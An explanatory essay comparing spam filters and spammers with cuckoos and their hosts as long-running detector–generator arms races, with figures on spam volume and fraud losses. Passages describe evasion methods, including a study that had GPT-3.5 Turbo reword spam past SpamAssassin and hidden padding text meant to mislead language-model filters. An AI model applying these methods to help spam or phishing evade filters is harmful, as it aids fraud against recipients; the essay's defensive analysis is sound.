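# Detectors against generators in long arms races: the evidence from spam filtering and biological coevolution

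## What it means for a detector or a generator to win

A generator is whatever produces deceptive items meant to pass as genuine, such as a spammer, a cuckoo, or a language model (an AI system that writes text) in a fraudster's hands. A detector is whatever tries to tell those items from genuine ones, such as a spam filter or a bird inspecting its eggs. Engineers have pitted filters against spammers for about thirty years, and biologists have studied deceiving species and their victims, which have evolved together for much longer. Both records bear on whether detectors can keep pace with people who now use AI to deceive by message, image or voice.

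In email, a contest might start with a message that appears to come from the recipient's bank and links to a copy of the bank's login page. This is phishing, which means impersonating someone the victim trusts in order to steal. In spear phishing, the fraudster writes the message for one particular person. The email provider's filter scores the message and sends it to the inbox or the spam folder. If too many copies go to spam, the fraudster changes the wording, sending address or link, and the provider has to retrain the filter on the new version.

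The common cuckoo is a brood parasite that lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise the young. Reed warblers, one of its hosts, can save their brood by throwing the foreign egg out. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, report experiments with painted resin eggs at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire. In 1985 and 1986, the warblers rejected 31 of 42 model eggs that looked unlike their own, but only 1 of 25 that resembled them.

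In an arms race, each side's improvements prompt counter-improvements by the other. The zoologists Dawkins and Krebs described the biological form in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), using cuckoos and their hosts as an example. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which adapts in turn. The exchange may escalate, but they also listed several ways it can end. Coevolution is the evolution of two species that each change the selection acting on the other. Spammers and filters can run an arms race, but they do not coevolve in this strict sense because neither passes on genes.

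### Why AI reopens the question

A convincing false message used to take a person time to write, and fraudsters working in a foreign language often made grammatical mistakes that helped readers and filters spot them. In a 2024 public notice, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, the FBI warned that AI tools reduce the time and effort needed to deceive people and correct errors that might otherwise alert victims. The notice also covers cloned voices of relatives in distress and live video calls with fake company executives. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied three years of malicious email, and according to Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses*, messages that criminals write with language models tend to be more formal and have fewer grammatical mistakes.

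AI also makes it easy to vary attacks. Signature filters look for patterns seen in earlier attacks. According to *The Rise of Adaptive Phishing* in Communications of the ACM, such filters have almost nothing to match if every phishing message is unique. This is less of a problem for filters that also weigh who sent a message and where its links lead.

Clumsy writing may have helped scammers as well as hurt them. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examined the well-known emails that promise a share in a West African fortune. Sending them costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and most of that work is wasted if the recipient grows suspicious before paying. An absurd letter puts off sceptics at the start, and those who still answer are the most likely to pay, so the scammer may have had good reason to leave it absurd. Herley bases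 this argument on a mathematical model of the scammer's costs, not on scammers' own accounts. If he is right, AI may matter more for handling replies than for polishing the first letter, because a chatbot that writes the replies removes the work that made the absurd letter worthwhile.

### Two opposing forecasts

In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions because so many of them came from AI. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, a 2026 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, begins with this case and describes what they call a "no-win" arms race. They explain that many institutions implicitly relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much text they received. Courts, newspapers, academic journals and employers now receive more than their staff can read. Some stop accepting submissions for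 a while, as Clarkesworld did, and others use AI to deal with the volume.

A better model helps the sender as well as the reader, because both use the same technology. Schneier and Sanders think it unlikely that any editor or tool can keep telling human from machine writing, and write that defensive AI "will never achieve supremacy". They still think institutions should use it, and that publications that want only human work will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Schneier (2023) had already said he did not expect detectors to win. Fortune's *How can you tell if AI wrote something* (2025) gives a reason. A detection tool has to be public to be useful, and public access also helps people who want to evade it.

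The contrary forecast is that defenders can contain AI deception by means similar to those that contained spam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about phishing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they expect little from attempts to make models refuse. They would put the main defences later in the attack, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating system security and staff training. These defences developed over decades against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can strengthen them, partly with AI, without changing the basic approach.

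Google's experience with Gmail gives this view some support. *Email scams surge over the holiday*, which Google published in December 2024, reports that a new language model the company had trained on phishing, malware and spam was blocking 20% more spam than before. Users also reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Both figures are Google's own, about its own product, and the second counts only scams that users noticed, so a scam that fooled its reader would be counted late or not at all.

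The two forecasts partly concern different tasks. Schneier and Sanders are mostly concerned with whether a machine wrote a text, and they see nothing wrong with a job seeker using AI to polish an honest CV. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with whether a message is an attack, whoever or whatever wrote it. An email filter can check the sender and the links, whereas a magazine editor may have only the story. Both pairs have human deceivers in mind, and most of the evidence on AI-made fraud is also about human deceivers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this misuse from misalignment, in which AI systems act against the intent of their own developers or users.

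### Two kinds of error and the base rate

A detector makes a false positive when it flags a genuine item as deceptive, and a false negative when it lets a deceptive item through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the false positive rate of an AI-text detector as the proportion of human-written text that it labels as AI, and the false negative rate as the proportion of AI text that it labels as human.

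Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more deception but also flags more genuine items, so whoever runs the detector has to choose which error to tolerate more of. Herley points out that this choice differs by field. For some kinds of surgery, an unnecessary operation is better than a missed one, while criminal courts would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one.

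How useful the flags are also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are deceptive. The table shows two cases in which a detector that catches 99% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones screens a million messages. In the first, one message in a thousand is fraudulent. In the second, 45% are spam, roughly spam's share of ordinary email traffic.

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 45% |
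|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages | 1,000 | 450,000 |
| Genuine messages | 999,000 | 550,000 |
| Deceptive messages caught | 990 | 445,500 |
| Deceptive messages missed | 10 | 4,500 |
| Genuine messages wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 5,500 |
| All flags | 10,980 | 451,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 99% |

The detector is identical in both columns. When fraud is rare, ten of every eleven flags fall on innocent mail, because there is so much more innocent mail to misjudge. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the proportion of deceptive items caught and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Raising *d* from 99% to 100% when fraud is rare hardly changes this share. To make half the flags right, the operator would have to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.1%, close to the base rate.

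Axelsson applied this to systems that detect computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the paper's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

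Throwing out an egg is risky for a reed warbler. In 8 of 17 ejections in 1985 and 1986, at least one of the bird's own eggs was also lost or damaged, so rejecting eggs benefits the warbler only when cuckoos are about. Thorogood and Davies found that showing the birds a model cuckoo at the nest in those years raised their rejection of well-matched eggs from 1 in 25 to 9 in 23. As cuckoos declined, the proportion of nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012, and rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 74% to 19%. Thorogood and Davies suggest that the warblers have evolved to adjust their defences to the risk they face.

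### Four measures of winning

"Winning" can mean at least four things in these contests:

- The share getting through is the proportion of deceptive items that the detector fails to stop.
- The volume sent is the number of deceptive items that generators put out, whether or not a detector stops them.
- The harm done is what victims lose, whether that is money or a season's offspring.
- The cost of defence is what the defending side pays, including the loss of genuine items that it wrongly rejects.

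Gmail does well on the first of these. *The mail you want, not the spam you don't* (Somanchi, 2015) put spam at less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and wanted mail landing in the spam folder at under 0.05%. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At a block rate of exactly 99.9%, around 10,000 a minute would still get through.

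Better filters may even increase the volume of spam sent. Plice, Pavlov and Melville reasoned in *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* (2009) that spammers compete for readers' limited attention. A filter removes most of the competition, so any spam that gets through has a better chance of earning money. Their models predict more spam in total as filters improve. They compared Bill Gates's promise in January 2004 that spam would be "solved" within two years with a New York Times headline from December 2006 reporting that it had doubled. They thought Gates was right if judged by the state of the inbox, but internet providers were carrying the extra traffic and passing on the expense, and filters sometimes blocked important mail. They also warned that email might next require payment before delivery or an advance arrangement between sender and receiver. Either could cut spam,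 but they would have considered it capitulation because it would end free and anonymous email.

Harm follows a different pattern. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, but are not among the ten costliest crime types on the FBI's list. Investment fraud drew 72,984 complaints and cost $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money, cost $3 billion. A filter could stop nearly all bulk spam and barely reduce losses like these, which can result from a few targeted messages. Some phishing losses may also be counted under other crime types, since a stolen password is often only the first step.

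The FBI's 2025 figures were the first to count AI-related scams separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives totals of 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, which is about 4% of all reported losses and some $40,000 per complaint. The true totals could well be higher, because victims can report the use of AI only if they know or suspect it.

The measures conflict for the warblers too. Between the mid-1980s and 2012, the share of badly matched model eggs that the birds accepted rose from 26% to 81%, so by that measure they were losing badly, at least against crude forgeries. Over the same years the number of cuckoos at Wicken Fen collapsed, in line with a decline across England, and very few warblers had a cuckoo egg in their nest.

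## Spam filtering from 1997 to 2026

Spam made up about 10% of all email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, when a large service such as Microsoft's Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages a day. Most users saw little of it, because filters improved over the same years. Spammers changed how they wrote or sent their messages to get past each new kind of filter, and engineers then had to change the filter again.

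### Filters that learn from words

The simplest filters block any message that contains a word on a fixed list. In 1997 a group at Microsoft Research began work on filters that learn from examples which words to look for. The researchers gave a program a collection of spam and a collection of good mail, and it counted how often each word occurred in both.

Naive Bayes is a simple way to turn those counts into a judgement about a new message. It starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for every word in the message:

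odds after reading = odds before reading × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Each *r* is the proportion of spam messages containing that word, divided by the proportion of good messages containing it. A ratio above 1 is evidence that a message is spam, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is not. Odds of *o* are the same as a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*). The method is called "naive" because multiplying the ratios is correct only if words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. "Credit" and "card" often appear together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice.

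Suppose that "winner" is ten times as common in spam as in good mail, while "agenda" and "minutes" are each twenty times as common in good mail as in spam. The following calculation starts from even odds.

| Words counted so far | Odds of spam | Chance of spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| "winner" | 10 | 91% |
| "winner", "agenda" | 0.5 | 33% |
| "winner", "agenda", "minutes" | 0.025 | 2% |

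The spammer kept the suspicious word and got the message through by adding two innocent ones. Spammers therefore began to pad their messages with ordinary words, often at the bottom, where readers would ignore them.

Operators also set their filters cautiously, since losing a genuine message is usually worse than letting an advertisement in. With a cutoff of 99%, the filter acts only when the odds that a message is spam reach 99 to 1. Two words like "winner" would be just enough, and a single "agenda" would then lower the probability of spam to 83%.

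Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam throughout that time. As more providers installed filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. Providers had to collect more examples and retrain more often, and by 2007 Hotmail was asking over 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good.

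Filter developers also replaced naive Bayes with better methods. One was logistic regression, which also gives each word a weight but adjusts all the weights together to best fit the training messages. Two words that always appear together then count as one piece of evidence instead of two. Such methods could halve the amount of spam that got past a filter.

### Disguised words and text in pictures

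A filter that weighs the words in an email must first identify them, and spammers attacked this step. Many emails contain HTML, the code that controls how a message looks on screen. A spammer could put an invisible HTML comment in the middle of "free", so that the reader saw the whole word but the filter received two meaningless fragments. Spammers also replaced letters with their numeric codes, which the mail program would turn back into letters. Mail servers handled too many messages to work out how each one would look on screen.

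Microsoft's engineers tracked both tricks at Hotmail. Encoded letters appeared in 5% of spam there in 2003 and 0% in 2004. Genuine mail hardly ever encodes an ordinary letter such as "e", so filters could treat the code itself as a sign of spam. Once filters did this, spammers dropped the trick. Over the same period, the share of Hotmail's spam that split words with comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to split a word, and some are hard to detect.

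Some researchers filtered spam with data compression instead of analyzing words. A compression program shrinks a file by exploiting patterns it has already processed. Researchers built one compression model from spam and another from good mail, then compared how much each shrank a new message. The models worked on a stream of bits, so the way a spammer broke up or encoded words mattered much less. These filters did better in tests than the usual learned filters, but the models were large. They could also contain pieces of the private mail used to build them, which made them awkward to share between users.

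Providers also used similarity matching. They collected known spam, partly from trap accounts that should never receive genuine mail, and blocked new messages that resembled it. Spammers responded by randomly changing each copy. Matching still helped providers who combined it with a learned filter, because a spammer who found a wording that beat the filter could no longer send it unchanged to millions of people.

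Spammers designed image spam to get past text filters. The sales pitch was a picture of text, and the actual text in the message was random and harmless. Software for reading text in images was too slow for mail servers at the time. At first the emails linked to pictures on websites, so many providers blocked images from the web. Spammers then embedded the pictures in the messages. When providers matched identical pictures, spammers varied them or cut them into pieces that came together only on the reader's screen.

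In 2007, researchers who had built and tested these filters doubted whether spammers were making progress. They had run old and new filters on old and new email and found no material difference linked to the email's age, so newer spam did not seem inherently harder to filter. Yet filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks older, and at Hotmail, spammers adapted within a week to some filtering techniques that had worked well on past mail. The researchers could not tell whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were just rotating among techniques. If they were rotating, a filter trained only on last month's mail would be vulnerable whenever an old technique returned.

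### Blocking the sender

Spammers can keep rewriting a message, but they have to send it from a computer with an IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. In the 1990s the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started a list of IP addresses that had sent spam, and other network managers used it to refuse mail from those addresses.

Address blocklists stop mail from some legitimate senders, who may share an address with a spammer or take over one that a spammer has used. Most lists updated every hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was blocked, and then moved to another. Others evaded the lists by renting botnets, which are networks of ordinary people's computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely. Specialists infected the machines and rented them out, in at least one case for $3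 per computer per month.

Defenders next went after the companies and servers that spammers depended on. In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a web host in San Jose, California, whose customers accounted for a large part of the world's spam. Later closures had less effect. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), which draws on an email security service that handled more than 3 billion connections a day, spam recovered in less than a month after the 2009 closure of a provider named 3FN, and in two days after the closure of another, Real Host. The security industry then concentrated on botnets, and towards the end of 2009 it severely damaged Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers.

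Botnet closures had a longer effect. In its yearly review, *Spam Evolution 2011*, the security company Kaspersky credited them with part of the fall in spam. Its analysts added that the remaining botnet owners had become wary of drawing attention and were sending smaller mailings to better-chosen recipients. The sources of spam also shifted, with the United States falling from first in 2010 to 16th in 2011, when Asia and Latin America together sent 59%.

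The disruption of Tycoon2FA, a criminal service that supplies ready-made phishing attacks, resembles the botnet closures. Microsoft disrupted the service's infrastructure in early March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), mail linked to Tycoon2FA fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. The steepest monthly fall, 74%, came in May, two months after the operation. These figures cover only one service, and some of its customers may have moved to a competitor.

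Spammers also need to give victims a link or phone number, and filters can block that too. In 2011 spammers hid their links behind web address shorteners, which gave every message a different link. They also put links and fake login pages in Google Docs and Google Spreadsheets. Kaspersky noticed that the spreadsheet pages had disappeared by the end of the year and thought Google had probably tightened its rules. Scammers were still exploiting the reputations of legitimate services in 2025. Kaspersky (2026) describes a scheme that sent spam through OpenAI's feature for inviting people to a team. The messages came from genuine OpenAI addresses, so filters could not identify them as spam by the sender's address.

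### Neural filters and the return of padding

Spammers were still disguising words in 2023. Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) mentions look-alike characters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing. Google responded with RETVec, which converts text into numbers that a neural network can process and is designed to cope with manipulated characters. Adding it to Gmail's filter raised the spam detection rate by 38% over the previous baseline and cut false positives by 19.4%, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Against Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023).

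In 2024 Google added a language model that it says blocks 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. A second model, which Google started using just before Black Friday, examines messages that another filter has flagged as risky and chooses which protections to apply. Google expected attackers to change tactics before that season ended, because it usually sees a second wave of attacks around then.

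Spammers can use language models too. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (2024), Josten and Weis tested whether a language model could help spam get past SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter with a Bayesian classifier. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old, to make spam less aggressive, replace spam-like wording and keep the links. They ran the test once on messages with full headers, which record details such as sender and route, and once on messages with only basic headers. Both times they used only messages that the filter had caught in their original wording.

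| | Full headers | Basic headers |
|---|---|---|
| Original spam sent to the filter | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Missed before any rewording | 904 (38.3%) | 1,902 (91%) |
| Reworded messages sent | 1,135 | 137 |
| Reworded messages missed | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |

The 73.7% therefore comes from 137 messages, and in that version of the test the filter had already missed nine out of ten before the language model reworded any. When the filter also had full headers to examine, rewording got fewer than one message in ten through. Replacing suspicious words one at a time from a prepared list got only 6 of 1,457 messages past the filter. A language model changes whole sentences, which removes many of the suspicious words at once.

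Josten and Weis could not say how much of the result was due to their method. The spam was almost 20 years old, and they ran SpamAssassin with its default settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 20% to 25% of the requests to reword spam, while the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. Rewording cost about 0.17 cents per message, which is trivial for a spammer who sends each version to thousands of people.

Padding has since returned, this time against filters that use language models. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (July 2026) reports more than a million phishing messages since April that contained hidden text. The visible text promised expiring rewards, points or gift cards. The hidden text was a long passage of harmless writing, such as a random story or project notes, with many words like "puppy", "training" and "book". These words were meant to offset "rewards",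 "expires" and "card", as "agenda" offset "winner" in the example above.

The senders hid the passage in several ways at once, in case a filter undid one of them. They cropped its visible area to nothing, set its height to zero and moved it thousands of pixels off the screen. Some put random characters at font size zero inside a word, so that readers saw "password" as normal but a filter searching for the word would not match it. Spammers had used much the same trick twenty years earlier, when they put an HTML comment inside "free".

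Hidden text can mislead a language model for a somewhat different reason than it misled naive Bayes. The model may read an email's source code with no indication of which parts the recipient will see. An invisible 400-word story can then make a 20-word lure look like part of a friendly message, so the model misjudges the email's purpose. AI can also write the padding with little effort and make every copy different. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which covers March 2024 to July 2025, also found more hidden text in malicious mail. Attackers were using it partly to confuse software that identifies an email's language.

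The million messages are those Barracuda detected. The company explains how hidden text could fool an AI filter but gives no figure for how often it did, and it sells a competing product. It recommends comparing the source code with what appears on the screen, which took too much computing power for mail servers in the early 2000s. A large difference between the two may be a useful warning sign, as encoded letters were in 2003. Some genuine newsletters also hide a line of preview text, so the filter would have to allow for that.

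The return of hidden text fits the 2007 suspicion that spammers rotate their techniques. The trick became useful again when providers introduced a new kind of filter with a similar weakness.

### Spam that gets through

In September 2025 Google repeated its 99.9% block rate for Gmail, this time only for phishing and malware. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective*, which gave the figure, also denied reports that Google had sent all its users a security warning.

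Google does not explain in its 2024 or 2025 statement how it calculated the 99.9% figure. As with the scams that users report, the count is most likely to leave out the best forgeries. Every message also counts the same, so a filter that stopped a million copies of one advertisement and missed one convincing fake invoice would score almost 100%. The figure leaves out the good mail that Gmail blocked by mistake.

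The reported improvements are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If Gmail was already blocking 99.9% of spam, a new model could not have raised that share by 20%. The 20% must be measured against something else, perhaps the spam that older filters missed, or it may partly reflect a rise in the amount of spam sent. It is also unclear what Google's 38% figure for RETVec is measured against.

The large providers have clearly done well against bulk spam. An inbox would be close to unusable if the filter let through even half of the spam that arrives, but spam has been a minor nuisance for most users since at least 2007. This success depends on continual work and on information beyond the words in the message. SpamAssassin with its default settings missed 38% of a collection of old spam even when it had the full headers.

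### The amount of spam sent

The figures below are Kaspersky's estimates of spam's share of email. They come from *Spam Evolution 2009*, the 2011 review and the *Spam and phishing* reports for 2015, 2017, 2018, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The figures for 2014, 2016 and 2019 are calculated from the changes Kaspersky reported for the following year. The last column converts each share into the number of spam messages for every 100 genuine ones.

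| Year | Spam's share of email | Spam per 100 genuine messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85.2% | 576 |
| 2010 | 82.2% | 462 |
| 2011 | 80.26% | 407 |
| 2014 | 66.76% | 201 |
| 2015 | 55.28% | 124 |
| 2016 | 58.31% | 140 |
| 2017 | 56.63% | 131 |
| 2018 | 52.48% | 110 |
| 2019 | 56.51% | 130 |
| 2020 | 50.37% | 101 |
| 2022 | 48.63% | 95 |
| 2023 | 45.60% | 84 |
| 2024 | 47.27% | 90 |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 82 |

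Spam fell from nearly six messages for every genuine one in 2009 to less than one in 2025. The 2025 ratio is still more than seven times that of 1998, when there were about 11 spam messages per 100 genuine ones. Nearly all the fall came before 2016, and since 2020 spam has stayed between 45% and just over 50% of email. Language models, which became widely available in late 2022, have not visibly raised that share.

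The estimates come from Kaspersky's own monitoring. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Malware in spam email* (2020) notes that such figures often depend on who a security company's clients are. It also found that Symantec's estimates for 2015 to 2017, at 53% to 55%, were close to Kaspersky's. Both companies' figures are for spam's share of email. They don't measure the total number of spam messages, which can rise while the share falls if people send more genuine mail.

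Filters may have contributed little to the decline in spam. Kaspersky's analysts attributed the early fall to botnet closures and to spammers choosing their recipients more carefully. Bizcommunity's *New favourite for spam and malware attacks* reports that they attributed the 2015 drop to advertisers moving to legal alternatives such as social networks and coupon services. The long decline also does not match Plice, Pavlov and Melville's prediction that better filters would bring more spam, although spam might have fallen further with worse filters.

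The spam that remained was often more dangerous. The share of email carrying malicious attachments rose from 0.85% in 2009 to 3.8% in 2011, while overall spam fell. Kaspersky's software blocked 246 million attempts to open phishing pages in 2017, 893 million in 2024 and 554 million in 2025. These counts depend on how many customers the company has and include links that reached people by routes other than email.

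### Losses to phishing and business email compromise

In March 2011 attackers sent emails to small groups of staff at the security company RSA. At least one employee opened an attached spreadsheet called "2011 Recruitment plan". It exploited a flaw that the software's maker had not yet fixed, and the attackers got into the company's systems. Kaspersky warned at the time that filters often miss such messages because there are so few copies, sometimes only one.

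Americans' reported losses show how much damage still gets through. The table uses the three-year comparison in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. Losses per complaint are total losses divided by the number of complaints.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing and spoofing** | | | |
| Complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
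| Losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| **Business email compromise** | | | |
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, but reported losses rose more than elevenfold. Victims may be losing more each time, or people who lose nothing may have stopped reporting. Changes in how the FBI or the victims classify a case could also explain some of the rise. Phishing also reaches people by text message and phone, which email filters do not screen.

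Losses from business email compromise have stayed at around $3 billion a year. Some of the fraudulent emails come from real accounts that criminals have taken over, and they may contain nothing unusual except a new bank account number. Better spam filters therefore seem to have done little to reduce these losses, though nobody knows how high they would be without the filters.

Some of the most effective protection comes after a fraudulent email has deceived its target, and it doesn't depend on the email looking suspicious. In March 2025 a homebuyer in Missouri received an email that appeared to come from a title company and sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudster's account. The FBI had the banks freeze the account. The next month a city government in Oregon lost over $6 million to another fraud that used the same account, and the earlier freeze allowed the city's bank to recall the transfer.

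### What filtering costs

Early filters did not have the computing power to work out what each message looked like on the screen, whereas providers now run neural networks on their mail. Internet companies still have to carry spam before they can discard it. There is almost one spam message for every genuine one, though this is a much smaller burden than in 2009. Companies also have to keep updating their filters because spammers keep adjusting.

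Spam filters harm users when they discard wanted mail. The best public figure for Gmail is still Google's 2015 claim that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. RETVec's 19.4% cut in false positives is a relative figure and does not show how many remain. At a rate of 0.05%, a user who gets 20 genuine emails a day would lose between three and four a year. One of them could be a job offer or a court notice, and the user may never learn that it arrived.

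## How arms races between species have ended

Spammers and filters are still adjusting to each other after about thirty years. Some contests between species are far older. Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, give 65,000 to 80,000 years for some races of the common cuckoo and their hosts, and about 3 million years for some races of the greater honeyguide, another brood parasite.

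Dawkins and Krebs described four possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach the state that suits it best and so prevent the other from doing the same. Both may settle at a point that suits them both, as Dawkins and Krebs thought flowers and bees had done. Or the two may go on cycling with no stable end.

For brood parasites, Feeney and colleagues distinguish continuing interaction from defeat. A continuing interaction may still be escalating, or it may have reached an equilibrium that depends on the drawbacks and benefits of the hosts' defences. Defeat means that one side dies out or the parasite switches to another host. Parasitic birds have higher extinction rates than their non-parasitic relatives, but in 2014 biologists still lacked evidence that a contest between parasite and host had driven either side extinct.

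### What winning means to biologists

*Evolutionary Conflict* (Queller and Strassmann, 2018) defines conflict in terms of a "joint phenotype", which is any trait or outcome that both parties can influence. The parties are in conflict if they gain from pushing it in opposite directions. When a cheetah chases an impala, the joint phenotype is whether the impala's flesh is alive or dead. For a cuckoo and a reed warbler, it is which chicks the warbler raises.

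The definition can also be written mathematically. Let *z* be the value of the joint phenotype, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the fitness of the two parties, which is roughly how many surviving offspring they leave. The covariance cov(*w*₁, *z*) is positive if the first party tends to do better when *z* is higher, and negative if it tends to do worse. The parties have a conflict of interest when cov(*w*₁, *z*) and cov(*w*₂, *z*) have opposite signs. If *z* is the chance that a warbler raises a cuckoo, a higher *z* helps the cuckoo and hurts the warbler. The definition also fits a fraudulent email if *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure money instead of offspring and *z* is the chance that the recipient believes the message.

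Winning then means keeping the joint phenotype near one's own optimum. It is a matter of degree, and it can take a lot of resources. Queller and Strassmann compare it with theft, where a society loses the stolen goods and also pays for locks, alarms, police and prisons. Dropping a defence to save resources can be disastrous if an enemy turns up later. Birds on Guam had no predators and lost their defences, and the brown tree snake wiped them out after it reached the island.

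### Cuckoos and reed warblers: long coexistence

The conference paper *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports that individual female cuckoos tend to favour one host species and lay eggs that resemble that host's, though the match is better for some hosts than others. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen in the 1980s threw out most of the badly matched model eggs and almost none of the well-matched ones. Over their long contest, the warblers had therefore become able to recognise poor imitations, which gave an advantage to cuckoos that laid closer matches.

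The two species also compete before the cuckoo lays. Reed warblers mob cuckoos, calling at them and attacking them to drive them from the nest. Common cuckoos appear to have evolved a resemblance to sparrowhawks, which makes small birds less willing to approach. Some warblers can tell the two apart, and others learn to mob cuckoos by watching their neighbours. Cuckoos also come in more than one colour form, and hosts are less likely to mob the rarer form.

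In *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses*, Thorogood and Davies also report that the share of warbler pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo fell from 90% to 38% as cuckoos became scarce at Wicken Fen. Because this defence weakened along with egg rejection, growing resistance is unlikely to have driven out the cuckoos, which were declining across England anyway.

Reed warblers that would throw out a strange egg will still feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. This kind of behaviour has two main explanations. The hosts may be lagging behind, not yet having evolved a defence that would benefit them. Or they may be at an equilibrium, where mistakes made in checking chicks would do more harm than the checking would prevent. Seeing a warbler feed a cuckoo chick is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

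### Fairy-wrens that miss the egg and abandon the chick

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, has the opposite pattern of defences. Its main parasite, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, easily gets past its defences at the egg stage, and the cuckoo chick pushes the other young out of the nest soon after hatching. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, found that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of the nests that held a lone Horsfield's chick. They abandoned every nest that held a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which lays in fairy-wren nests only occasionally, and never deserted a brood of their own.

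In these observations, the wren as a detector had a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 60% against the specialist and zero against the occasional visitor. We would expect this difference if the specialist's chicks had evolved to resemble the host's young, and Langmore and colleagues suggest that rejection by hosts selected for this mimicry. Langmore and Kilner (2010), in *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*, describe the relationship as a series of host defences and cuckoo counter-adaptations.

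University of Cambridge researchers have identified some of the cues that the wrens use. Fairy-wrens usually raise three or four chicks, so a lone chick is suspicious. The wrens are also more likely to reject a chick whose begging call sounds wrong, and they get better at this as they gain experience with their own young. A female that rejects the chick stops feeding it and starts building a new nest, and the cuckoo starves.

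Better mimicry can make a cuckoo chick's call more convincing, but it can't hide that the chick is alone in the nest. The chick is alone because it has removed its nestmates, and to avoid this sign it would have to leave them there and share its food. Some fraud has a similar weakness, since even a fraudulent business email that looks perfect may have to ask for payment into a new account.

By the time a wren abandons its nest, its brood is already dead, but leaving spares the bird weeks of raising a cuckoo and lets it start again. Freezing a fraudster's bank account also takes effect only after someone has been fooled, though it can sometimes recover the money.

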